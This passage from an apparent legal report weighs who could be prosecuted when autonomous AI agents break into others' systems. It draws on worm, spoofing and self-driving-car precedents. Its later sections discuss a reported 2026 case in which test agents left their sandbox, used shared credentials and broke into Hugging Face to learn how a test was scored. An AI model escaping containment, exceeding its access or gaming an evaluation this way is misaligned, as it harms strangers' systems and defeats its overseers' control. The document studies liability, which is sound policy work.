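Onel de Guzman, the student in Manila who wrote ILOVEYOU, admitted writing it only two decades later. BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila* reports that he could not afford internet access and at first sent his program only to people in the Philippines, where the stolen passwords would work. In spring 2000 he added a feature that emailed the program to all of a victim's contacts. He sent it to someone in Singapore and went out drinking. Within a day the program had reportedly infected 45 million computers. De Guzman said he was surprised that it reached Europe and the United States.

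The Philippines had no law against hacking. Investigators spent more than a month looking for a suitable offence before trying theft and a 1998 law on the fraudulent use of credit cards, passwords and similar "access devices". A senior justice official, Elmer Bautista, had already advised that the access-device law did not cover the case because a hacker intends to destroy files, not to defraud anyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules*. His reasoning was odd, since the program collected passwords, but prosecutors dropped the charge. CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook* reported that they also found too little evidence of theft. Police had raided the home and found 17 diskettes but no computer, and de Guzman later said his mother had hidden his equipment.

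In June 2000 the Philippines adopted a law that punishes hacking and the introduction of viruses with six months to three years in prison, according to DigitalFilipino's *Salient Features of Republic Act 8792*. The law could not apply to acts committed that May. The US Constitution also forbids retroactive criminal laws, so if Congress created an offence for harm by unsupervised agents, prosecutors could not apply it to the July 2026 break-in.

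According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison* (2005), Jeffrey Lee Parson modified the Blaster worm, which someone else had written, so that he could control certain infected computers. He then released it from about 50 computers he had already hijacked. He was 18 and had a history of mental illness, which the judge took into account. His case is a useful precedent for a deployer who strips the safeguards from someone else's downloadable model and sends it to attack strangers. Such a deployer could not avoid blame by pointing out that another company had done most of the work.

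The Sasser case shows how victims' silence can weaken a prosecution. Delta Air Lines had to cancel flights, and a Finnish bank closed its 130 branches as a precaution. But prosecutors could document only about €130,000 of damage because many companies did not want to admit to security holes, according to DW's *Sasser Worm Maker Gets Light Sentence* (2005). The missing evidence mattered little to the verdict because Sven Jaschan, a German teenager, confessed. The court found him guilty on seven counts and put him on probation for three years (Sayer, *Sasser Worm Creator Sentenced*, 2005). Undocumented losses could matter more in an American case involving an AI agent, because several of the heavier CFAA penalties depend on losses of at least $5,000.

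The makers of Mirai, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, also had to do 2,500 hours of community service each and pay $127,000 in restitution. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance* credits them with extensive help in other investigations, which probably kept them out of prison. According to Krebs (2018), they were renting out parts of the network to other criminals when the FBI first questioned two of them. That autumn, Jha published Mirai's source code on a criminal forum, and others used it to build new versions for their own attacks.

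The three men pleaded guilty over the network they had run themselves, so the case leaves open how far a person is responsible for what strangers do with published code. Nobody held the men criminally responsible for the later attacks, but prosecutors had little reason to try, since they already had confessions to the original ones. The outcome therefore offers little reassurance to developers who release downloadable models.

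### Intent in the design of a trading program

Michael Coscia traded futures, contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In 2011 he commissioned two programs that placed small orders he wanted filled and large orders he did not. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017) describes one round of copper trading. The program offered five contracts for sale at 32,755, slightly above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750, which made demand look strong, and another trader bought the five contracts at 32,755.

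The program then reversed the trick. It offered to buy five contracts at 32,750 and put 184 contracts up for sale at falling prices. This made copper seem plentiful, and another trader sold at 32,750. The program immediately cancelled the large orders. Each round took about two-thirds of a second and gained only five points on five contracts, but the programs repeated it tens of thousands of times and made Coscia $1.4 million in about ten weeks.

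Traders call this spoofing, and Congress made it a crime in 2010. The offence is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can complete the trade. Honest traders cancel orders too, so the prosecution had to prove that Coscia already intended to cancel his large orders when he placed them. Coscia pointed out that high-speed traders cancel 98% of their orders, and he argued that his large orders were real because anyone quick enough could have accepted them.

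Most of the proof against Coscia came from how his programs worked. They cancelled large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as another trader filled part of one, or once the small order was filled. Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. When officials asked why the program protected only the large orders from being filled, Coscia answered that it was just programmed that way.

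A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction, saying that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved his intent but that a jury could easily infer it from all the evidence together. The same court again treated spoofing as fraud in a 2025 case against three former JPMorgan traders, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*.

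A prosecutor could examine an agent's configuration in the same way. Suppose a deployer gives an agent standing instructions to change its network address whenever a website blocks it and to delete its logs every hour. A jury might infer that whoever wrote those instructions expected the agent to access systems without permission, even if nobody ordered a particular break-in.

Mukherjee and Chang propose a broader version of this method, in which courts would treat an AI's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. Safety features are good evidence because people choose them, but goals are more doubtful. Coscia's programs placed decoy orders because he had asked for them. A trained model, however, can pursue a goal that nobody asked for, and its conduct is then weak evidence of what its developer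 wanted.

Statistics have the same limitation. The fill rate of 0.08% was strong evidence against Coscia because he had ordered the rules that produced it. If agents broke into strangers' systems in 5% of their test runs, that figure would describe the agents' behaviour, but it would be evidence against the developer's staff only if the staff had seen it and carried on.

### The programmer who sold the tool

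Coscia's programmer testified for the prosecution and faced no charges. But in 2018 prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company, Edge Financial Technologies, had written software for a London trader, Navinder Sarao. Sarao used it to spoof a stock futures market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar* lists one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing.

During the 2019 trial, the judge threw out the conspiracy charge because prosecutors had no evidence of an agreement between the two men, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019). The jury then split ten to two in Thakkar's favour on the remaining counts, and the government chose not to try him again.

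The dispute was about what Thakkar knew. One function of his software kept Sarao's large orders at the back of the queue, where other traders were unlikely to fill them. Prosecutors saw this function as a spoofing tool. According to Perkins Coie, Thakkar had never met Sarao in person, and he said Sarao had told him only that he wanted to keep his orders at the back. Edge received $24,000 for the work and no share of the millions Sarao made in profit.

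The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, had also brought a civil case. Under a settlement that Rosen (2020) describes, the commission would drop its claims against Thakkar, and the company, Edge, would pay $72,600 and accept a permanent injunction.

Thakkar built a particular function at one trader's request, and ten jurors still weren't convinced that he was guilty. A developer that sells access to an AI model usually knows even less about its customers' plans, because it sells the same model to millions of people for purposes it mostly never hears about. This defence wouldn't help OpenAI over the July attack, however, because the company was running its own agents.

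### Driverless cars and the people watching them

Coscia's programs followed rules he had asked for. Automated cars are more like AI agents in one respect, because their software decides what to do from moment to moment and can make a choice nobody wanted.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Federal accident investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but it kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and it failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

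Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. A television talent show was streaming on her phone, although her lawyers said she was only listening to it. In March 2019 a county prosecutor said there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

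Prosecutors had some evidence they could have used against Uber. The company had stopped putting a second person in each car a few months before the crash, and days before it a manager had warned executives by email about frequent accidents and poorly trained safety drivers. The investigators criticised Uber's safety culture as well as Vasquez. No court considered whether Uber's conduct was a crime, so the case did not establish that companies are innocent in such circumstances.

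Kevin Aziz Riad was using Tesla's Autopilot on 29 December 2019 when his car left a motorway near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit another car. The crash killed two people in the other car, Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Autopilot can steer, brake and accelerate, but Tesla tells drivers to stay ready to take over. Data from the car suggested that Aziz Riad had a hand on the wheel but had not braked in the six minutes before the crash.

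Prosecutors charged the driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, apparently the first US felony case over a fatal crash involving a widely used driver-assistance system. He pleaded no contest, which leads to a conviction without an admission of guilt, and a judge sentenced him to two years' probation in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla, which made the car.

In both cases, prosecutors could name one person whose job was to watch a single car on a single trip. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July test, and nobody was assigned to watch any particular one. The staff member most like Vasquez would be someone on call who received an alarm and let the test continue. But the charges against Vasquez and Aziz Riad did not require proof that they intended the collision or even knew about it, whereas hacking laws mostly require proof of intent or knowledge.

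A deployer could also reduce its employees' risk of prosecution by assigning nobody to watch the system. Prosecutors in Arizona and California charged the drivers, and a car without a driver leaves them no such person to charge, even though removing the driver does not make the car any safer.

### Cruise and the false report

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

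The criminal case against Cruise was about the written report it sent the next day to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. The report left out the dragging, which Cruise staff already knew about. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge later if the company kept to the settlement. Cruise had already agreed to pay the regulator a civil penalty of $1.5 million over its incomplete reports.

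Charging Cruise over its report avoids most of the difficulty with unsupervised agents. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone at Cruise intended the taxi to drag a pedestrian, or even that the company had designed it carelessly, because the report was written by people who knew what it omitted.

Prosecutors could use this offence against an AI developer that hid part of a break-in from federal investigators, for example by telling the FBI about stolen passwords but not about a copied customer database. OpenAI's email to Services Australia is a poor match because, although its subject line was misleading, it disclosed that the model had entered the server and created a file there. A conviction would punish only the concealment, not the break-in. A developer that reported everything promptly would not be guilty of the offence, which gives companies a good reason to be candid.

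### The Random Darknet Shopper

The case most similar in kind to an unsupervised agent, though not in scale, is a Swiss art project. In October 2014 the artist group !Mediengruppe Bitnik gave a simple program $100 a week in bitcoin. Each week the program bought a random item from Agora, a hidden online market, and had it posted to an art gallery in St. Gallen. The artists wanted to show the public what such markets sold and to ask who is responsible when a program breaks the law.

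The program's purchases included a scan of a Hungarian passport, a set of master keys, counterfeit jeans, a baseball cap with a hidden camera and ten ecstasy pills. The gallery displayed them all. On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the local prosecutor's office seized the program and its purchases. Three months later the authorities dropped the case against the artists, destroyed the pills and returned everything else.

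The authorities seized this project's program as an object, as they might seize a burglar's crowbar, and did not arrest it. The World Economic Forum's *What happens if intelligent machines commit crimes?* states that a robot "has already been arrested for buying drugs", probably referring to this project.

Nobody had chosen the pills, but the artists had good reason to expect an illegal purchase. Drugs made up a large share of what Agora sold, and even if only one in ten of the affordable items had been illegal, 12 random purchases would have had about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9^12) of including at least one. The artists accepted responsibility for what the program bought. Under Swiss law, people act intentionally if they consider an offence possible and accept that it may happen, a broader definition than the CFAA's. Intent would therefore probably have been easier to prove in St. Gallen than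 in an American court.

The prosecutor instead closed the case on the ground that the public interest in the questions raised by the artwork justified possessing and showing the drugs, so the decision doesn't support the idea that people escape liability when software makes the choice. An AI company might claim that its safety tests also serve the public, but the artists exposed strangers to very little risk, whereas OpenAI's agents took over another company's servers.

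### Release, design and supervision

The worm writers were guilty because they released programs that they had built or modified to enter other people's computers. The rules Coscia ordered for his software showed his intent. Vasquez and Aziz Riad each failed to supervise a car they were responsible for watching. A prosecutor in an agent case would likewise look at who started the agent, what instructions and access they gave it, and what they did when warned.

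Starting an agent is weaker evidence than releasing the worm was against Morris, because it is an ordinary business decision and the person who makes it may know of no feature that makes the agent likely to attack a stranger. A deliberate instruction to evade blocks or hide activity would make the case more like Coscia's. An alarm that named the victim would make it more like the driving cases and, unlike the evidence in those cases, might also prove knowledge of the break-in.

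None of these cases involved a harmful goal that arose in the software. The Morris worm spread too far because its author misjudged a number. The Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian because its software misclassified a collision, and the Random Darknet Shopper bought ecstasy by chance. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke into Hugging Face to gain an advantage in a test. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. In the hacking and trading cases that ended in conviction, a person had decided to enter someone else's computers or deceive other traders. In the evidence published about the July break-in, only agents decided to enter someone else's computers.

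## Choosing whom to charge

By early December 2026, no prosecutor had publicly charged anyone over that year's break-ins by unsupervised agents. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported no criminal charges as of 13 October, and California's lawsuit of 16 November is a civil case. Federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer in October, but for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*).

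Federal officials have given little sign that charges are coming. The FBI had announced no investigation by late September, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). FBI Director Kash Patel suggested at a congressional hearing that the bureau would pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche set a wider test, saying the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. Under Patel's test, OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to be pursued, because they built their models for lawful purposes.

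### The candidates

A prosecutor would probably start with the people closest to the agent and work outwards.

| Candidate | Best theory | Evidence it needs | Likeliest defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Ordered the break-in, or saw it happening and let it go on | The request, and proof of what the user saw | Asked only for a lawful result |
| Engineer who ran the agent | Told it to continue after learning that it was in a stranger's system | An alert that named the victim, and proof that the engineer read it | Did not understand the alert |
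| Manager who approved the run | Approved it knowing that it would involve unauthorised access | Approval records and earlier incident reports | Relied on the engineers' assurances |
| Deploying company | Answers for a guilty employee | Proof of the employee's crime | No employee committed one |
| Developer | The same for its own tests, or aiding a customer's crime | What staff knew about the test or the customer | The customer bypassed the safeguards |
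| Publisher of a downloadable model | Supplied a hacking tool | Internal risk assessments and marketing | The model has many lawful uses |
| Person hired by the agent | Knowingly helped with a crime | Messages from the agent, and the size of the payment | Did not know what the job was for |

The user's exact words matter most. A clerk who asks the debt-collection agent to recover an invoice has a good defence, but loses it by adding "get into his bank account if you have to". Krook would also hold a criminal user responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if the user foresaw it as possible. But Krook relies on the test in *Chan Wing-siu* (1985), which the UK Supreme Court rejected in *Jogee*.

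The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests a recklessness theory against the engineer. A prosecutor could argue that running a highly capable model on a hacking task, with its safeguards off and some internet access, disregards a known risk. Recklessness covers only the damage, so the prosecutor would still need the alert to prove that the access was intentional.

A manager usually knows less than the engineer about a particular run but more about the pattern of earlier ones. Alston & Bird advises companies to keep records of testing authorisations, permissions and approvals, which a prosecutor could also use to identify who approved a test. The date of the approval matters too. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, described research suggesting that OpenAI's agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange in September. A manager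 who approved a similar test that month would find it hard to claim surprise, although awareness of a general danger is only evidence of recklessness, not proof of it.

A developer that sells access to its model can blame the customer. In English law, a free and deliberate act by someone else can break the chain of causation, and Krook expects developers to argue that a customer broke it by tricking the model past its safeguards. Krook would allow this defence only against sophisticated tricks, so that a developer with weak safeguards could not use it. Courts are also reluctant to punish people for failing to act. They have made exceptions for car owners who sat beside a dangerous driver and did nothing, but Krook points out that a developer is not sitting beside the agent. The comparison is closer than that suggests, because a commercial model runs on the developer's own computers and the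 developer can stop it at any step. Unlike the car owner, though, the developer usually cannot see the danger as it develops.

The publisher of a downloadable model can't stop it from doing harm after release. According to Forkast, a proposal in Florida would apply the state's aiding and abetting law to anyone who owns, controls, distributes or profits from an AI system. Federal law would make that difficult. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a civil case, the US Supreme Court held that gun makers do not aid illegal sales merely by knowing that some dealers make them. British law reaches further, because section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act punishes anyone who supplies an article believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. A publisher whose own tests showed that criminals would want the model might have to explain why it released the model anyway. But both theories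 depend on somebody else committing a crime, and the publisher hasn't aided anyone if a downloaded agent breaks into a server without any person intending it.

### People hired by an agent

An agent with a payment card can hire people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where agents advertise physical jobs such as taking photographs or attending meetings. Suppose an agent pays a courier $80 to visit the dental practice from the earlier example and plug a small device into its router. If the agent tells the courier that this is routine maintenance, the courier is an "innocent agent" in the legal sense. English law requires an accomplice to know at least the essential facts of the crime. A courier who suspects the truth and avoids asking may be wilfully blind, especially if the fee is suspiciously high, such as $800.

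Dividing the work among several people makes it harder to prove what each of them knew, because each may know only about one lawful errand. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* notes that one person photographing a building and another collecting a package would not normally raise an alarm.

Krook counts 20 combinations of five scenarios and four actors (user, agent, developer and hired worker), and finds clear liability in one, conditional liability in ten and none in nine. This somewhat overstates the gap in liability, because five of those nine involve the AI agent, which no court can convict in any scenario. In the scenario most relevant here, an agent commits a crime while pursuing a lawful task, and Krook finds that only the hired worker might be guilty. When the user is also anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can find,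 which gives them a strong reason to look for something to charge the worker with.

### How a company can be guilty

Under American federal law, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved this rule, called *respondeat superior*, in a 1909 case about illegal railway rebates. It applies even if the employee is junior or the company had forbidden the act. So if an engineer reads that an agent is inside the dental practice's system and tells it to carry on, the engineer's employer can be criminally liable too. If the engineer learns of the break-in only the next morning, there is no employee's crime to attribute to the company.

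Prosecutors have sometimes tried to fill this gap by adding together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each time using several smaller cheques, and the bank should have reported them. The judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew them all. An appeals court upheld the bank's conviction.

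Later courts have been wary of this idea. In a civil fraud case in 2010, another federal appeals court doubted that a company could have a guilty state of mind if none of its employees did. At OpenAI, one team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in May, and the responders who found the message board in June may not have known this. Adding their knowledge together might prove that the company knew its agents were escaping, but it would not prove the intent that the CFAA requires, which is that the company meant them to enter Hugging Face.

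To decide whether a company was guilty of a crime, English courts traditionally considered only the few people who could be called its "directing mind and will". This made small firms easier to convict than large ones, where directors seldom deal with details. Since December 2023, a company has also been guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within the scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, so the head of a large testing department might qualify. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the rule to all offences, including computer misuse. The rule helps prosecutors if that department head reads the alert and orders the test to continue, but they must still show that the head is personally guilty.

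Australia's federal Criminal Code goes furthest in attributing fault to companies. A company can have the required intention, knowledge or recklessness, even if no individual did, if its corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the offence or if it failed to create a culture that required compliance. The prosecution must still prove a prohibited act by an employee, agent or officer. Because Australia's rule on causation is broad, a prosecutor in the Medicare case could try to argue that an employee committed the act by starting the AI agent, and that the company's culture supplied the mental element.

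This may be the best existing theory against a developer whose staff knew nothing about a particular break-in. The evidence would resemble the allegations in California's complaint, which claims that OpenAI put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI's best answer would be that a culture of haste is different from one that tolerates hacking, and that it told its agents to work in a sandbox. Australian courts have had few chances to decide how much proof the provision requires.

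Krook finds support for a similar approach in *Productivity Partners*, a 2024 civil case in Australia's High Court. The court held a private college responsible for the predictable results of dropping two checks against enrolling people in courses they did not want. It treated a company's systems as evidence of the company's state of mind. Krook would extend this to AI developers, so that poor testing and a weak safety culture could amount to recklessness. Most hacking laws, however, require more than recklessness about access.

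Executives can be harder to charge because warnings may never reach them. American food and drug law addresses this with the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain whose Baltimore warehouse had rats. Park had delegated the cleaning, but he had the power to prevent the violation and had not done so. He was fined $250. In a later case, two egg company executives were sentenced to three months in jail after their eggs spread salmonella. The doctrine works because Congress created a food offence that requires no guilty mind. The CFAA contains no such offence, so a prosecutor could not use the doctrine to charge the head of an AI company under that act.

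### Whether an agent can count as an employee

*Respondeat superior* would solve most of these problems if it applied to AI agents. OpenAI's agents were doing the company's work, so if they had been employees, prosecutors could have charged the company. A public interest law group used similar reasoning in a civil suit, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

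A criminal court would probably reject the argument that a company is liable for its AI agent's acts as it would be for an employee's. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that judges often consult, requires a legal agent to be a person or an organisation and treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The rule for employees also attributes the employee's guilty mind to the company, so a court would first have to decide that software can have one.

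The law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed in 2023 that the law treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls and benefits from it. Companies would then gain no legal advantage by giving a risky job to software instead of a person. The rule would be harsh, because American companies have no general defence that they supervised an employee carefully. Courts would also need a rule for hijacked agents. If an outsider hides instructions on a web page and the debt-collection agent follows them, the agent is no longer working for the firm, much like an employee who has taken a bribe from a competitor.

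### Charges that do not depend on the agent's act

Prosecutors can avoid the question of who intended the break-in by charging people for what they did afterwards, as they did when Cruise filed its false report. The closest case in computer security is that of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief. In 2016 two hackers copied data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, was investigating an earlier breach at the company. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025.

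Only part of that case would apply to a break-in by an unsupervised agent. Concealing a felony is a crime only if somebody committed the felony, and an agent's break-in is not a felony if nobody had the necessary intent. Obstruction doesn't require an underlying felony, so a security chief who hid an agent's break-in from a federal agency investigating the company could face the same obstruction charge as Sullivan.

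The federal law on false statements covers lies to investigators, even when the speaker is not under oath, and carries up to five years in prison. It also covers investigations by committees of Congress. Members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask about the Hugging Face breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. A company can usually decline to answer such a letter, but a knowingly false answer on an important point could be a crime.

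Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries a much longer sentence, even if the investigation has not started. An engineer who cleared a server an hour after reading about Hugging Face's police report would struggle to explain clearing it as a routine repair.

Staying silent is harder to prosecute than lying. OpenAI's delay in telling Services Australia about the Medicare incident, for example, involved no false statement to an investigator. Breaking a reporting duty is often not a crime either. Under California's SB 53, a developer that fails to report a critical safety incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. California's complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. According to Johnson, it alleges that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.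 An incomplete answer usually leads to a dispute in civil court, but it is more likely to be a crime if someone destroyed or falsified the missing material.

### Whether to bring a case at all

A prosecutor can decline to charge someone even when there is enough evidence to do so. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research protects some people who use agents. Suppose a researcher has an agent look for flaws in one company's website, but the agent also enters a supplier's system. If the researcher had given the agent a list of permitted addresses and had someone watch the run, that would help show that the work was designed to avoid harm.

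Prosecutors also consider the victim's attitude, although it does not bind them. Delangue's statement that he saw no malicious intent would help OpenAI. But The Record reports that after the break-in OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives access to advanced models without the usual safety filters. A prosecutor might give less weight to forgiveness from a company the suspect was helping. Hugging Face also can't forgive OpenAI on behalf of the Modal customer whose program the agents took over, or the users whose credentials they used.

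Besides prosecuting a company or doing nothing, prosecutors can offer it a deferred prosecution agreement. They file a charge but agree to drop it later if the company admits the facts, pays a penalty and makes specified changes. An agreement with an AI developer could require outside inspection of its sandboxes, which a fine alone would not. But no court then decides whether the company's conduct was a crime, so the next prosecutor has no precedent to use.

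The Boeing 737 MAX case shows both the attraction and the risk of charging a company. The plane's flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about the software, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors charged one individual, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had dealt with the regulator, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement, but a judge dismissed the case against the company the following year at the department's request.

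Forkner left a trail of messages and had a specific task, which made him easier to charge than the people who had set the schedule and budget. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. At an AI developer, that person would probably be whoever was on call. The staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June are easy to connect with the later break-in, but they had not chosen to launch tens of thousands of agents or to let many of them share one credential. If prosecutors charged them on thin evidence, other engineers would avoid being on call and write less down.

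An engineer who knowingly keeps an agent inside a hospital's network deserves a charge, however junior they are. But before charging, a prosecutor should ask who had the authority and the money to make the test safe, and what those people had been told.

### Strict liability and guardrail offences

Krook proposes several new offences to close the gap. Users and hired workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers would be strictly liable for agents that cause serious harm to society as a whole. Knowingly bypassing a model's guardrails would be a separate offence. At the Senate hearing on the Hugging Face hack, the law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

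Krook compares an escaped agent with a dangerous animal. Under Britain's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage was sound. ABC News quotes Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, who also uses a tiger as his example but would blame an owner for carelessness in leaving the cage unlocked. The Animals Act also leads to compensation, whereas Krook wants a criminal offence. It is easier to justify making a careful owner pay for damage than giving that owner a criminal record.

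Krook models developers' liability on chemical pollution law, where strict liability encourages companies to prevent leaks. Krook acknowledges the objection that researchers have tried for years to stop tricks that defeat safeguards, without eliminating them. A developer might therefore be convicted for failing to do what nobody knows how to do. Strict liability could also discourage disclosure. If each of Anthropic's notices to victims had amounted to a confession, its lawyers would have had good reason to oppose the search that uncovered the incidents.

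The guardrail offence would mainly cover users who trick a commercial model into helping with a crime. Krook concedes that it could also cover researchers who trick models to find weaknesses, so it would need an exception for them. It would not have applied in July, because OpenAI had deliberately run its own models without the usual safeguards.

### Failure-to-prevent offences

Britain has used a milder rule against corporate crime since the Bribery Act 2010. If someone acting for a company pays a bribe to benefit it, the company is guilty unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Parliament later created similar offences for tax evasion and fraud. The fraud offence took effect in September 2025 and covers only large organisations. The prosecution does not have to show for any of these offences that anyone in management knew about the crime.

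The existing offences would have to be changed to cover AI agents, because they require a person to commit the underlying crime. A new law would have to cover any act by an agent that would be a crime if a person had done it with the necessary intent. The prosecution would then prove the break-in, and the company would have to show that its precautions were reasonable.

OpenAI would have had difficulty with that defence in July because it had continued the tests despite several warning signs, though it could answer that no company had seen agents cooperate like this before. In the dental practice case, the defence might succeed if the engineer had tested the sandbox and the gap was hard to find. A strict liability offence would treat the two companies alike.

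The main weakness is the word "reasonable". Companies may respond by buying training courses and writing manuals that show diligence without making the agents safer. Courts might also accept whatever most developers do, even if it is too little. English negligence law, as Krook mentions, already addresses this by letting professionals rely on common practice only if it stands up to logical scrutiny. Lawmakers could reduce the effect on disclosure by counting prompt notice to victims as part of reasonable procedures.

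US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill with some of the same features. It would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes the conditions for liability. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss.

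Since every leading developer now knows that its agents can hack, a trial under the bill would mostly be about safeguards. The phrase "should have known" would allow a conviction for negligence, which is enough for a civil claim but unusual as the basis for a serious crime. The British offences make this less harsh by punishing only the company, with a fine. Murphy wants executives punished too, possibly with jail. The threat would give them a strong personal reason to ask about failed tests, but the punishment would be hard to defend if a court had found only that they were careless.

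### Punishing the AI itself

Some scholars have considered charging the agent itself. In addition to the theory about natural and probable consequences, Gabriel Hallevy proposed in 2010 that an AI system could be directly liable if it carried out the prohibited act and met the offence's mental requirement. He argued that taking in and analysing information could count as knowledge, and that pursuing a goal could count as intention. He treated deleting the software as equivalent to the death penalty, and taking it out of use for a fixed period as equivalent to imprisonment.

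Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch examined the idea of punishing AI systems themselves in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They took it seriously because the law already punishes companies, which have no minds or bodies of their own. A conviction could express society's condemnation and, by depriving the owner of a valuable system, encourage developers to be careful. But they concluded that the drawbacks outweighed these benefits. A criminal trial would require some form of legal personhood, which might lead to demands for rights, and lawmakers could get most of the same benefits by changing civil liability and the criminal law that applies to people. They discussed, as one option, naming a responsible person in advance for each AI system.

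Krook objects that a court would achieve nothing by punishing one running copy of an agent, because the user could start another. If the court punished the whole model, it would also shut down copies that had done nothing wrong.

In the July case, OpenAI had already locked away the research model behind most of the agents, so sentencing that model would have added nothing. Banning GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the others, would have cut off its customers and cost OpenAI revenue. The ban would in practice have punished the company without a prosecutor having to prove it had done anything wrong.

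## Civil suits and state investigations when nobody is charged

Alabama ordered OpenAI to hand over records six weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, and California sued the company in November. Both states acted under civil law, which let them proceed without first identifying a guilty person.

### Why civil cases came first

A civil plaintiff usually only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. If a jury thought there was a 70% chance that OpenAI's managers knew agents were escaping, that should be enough for a plaintiff to prove the point, but not for a prosecutor.

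Many civil claims also don't require intent. Carelessness that causes harm is enough for negligence, and a business can break California's Unfair Competition Law without meaning to deceive anyone.

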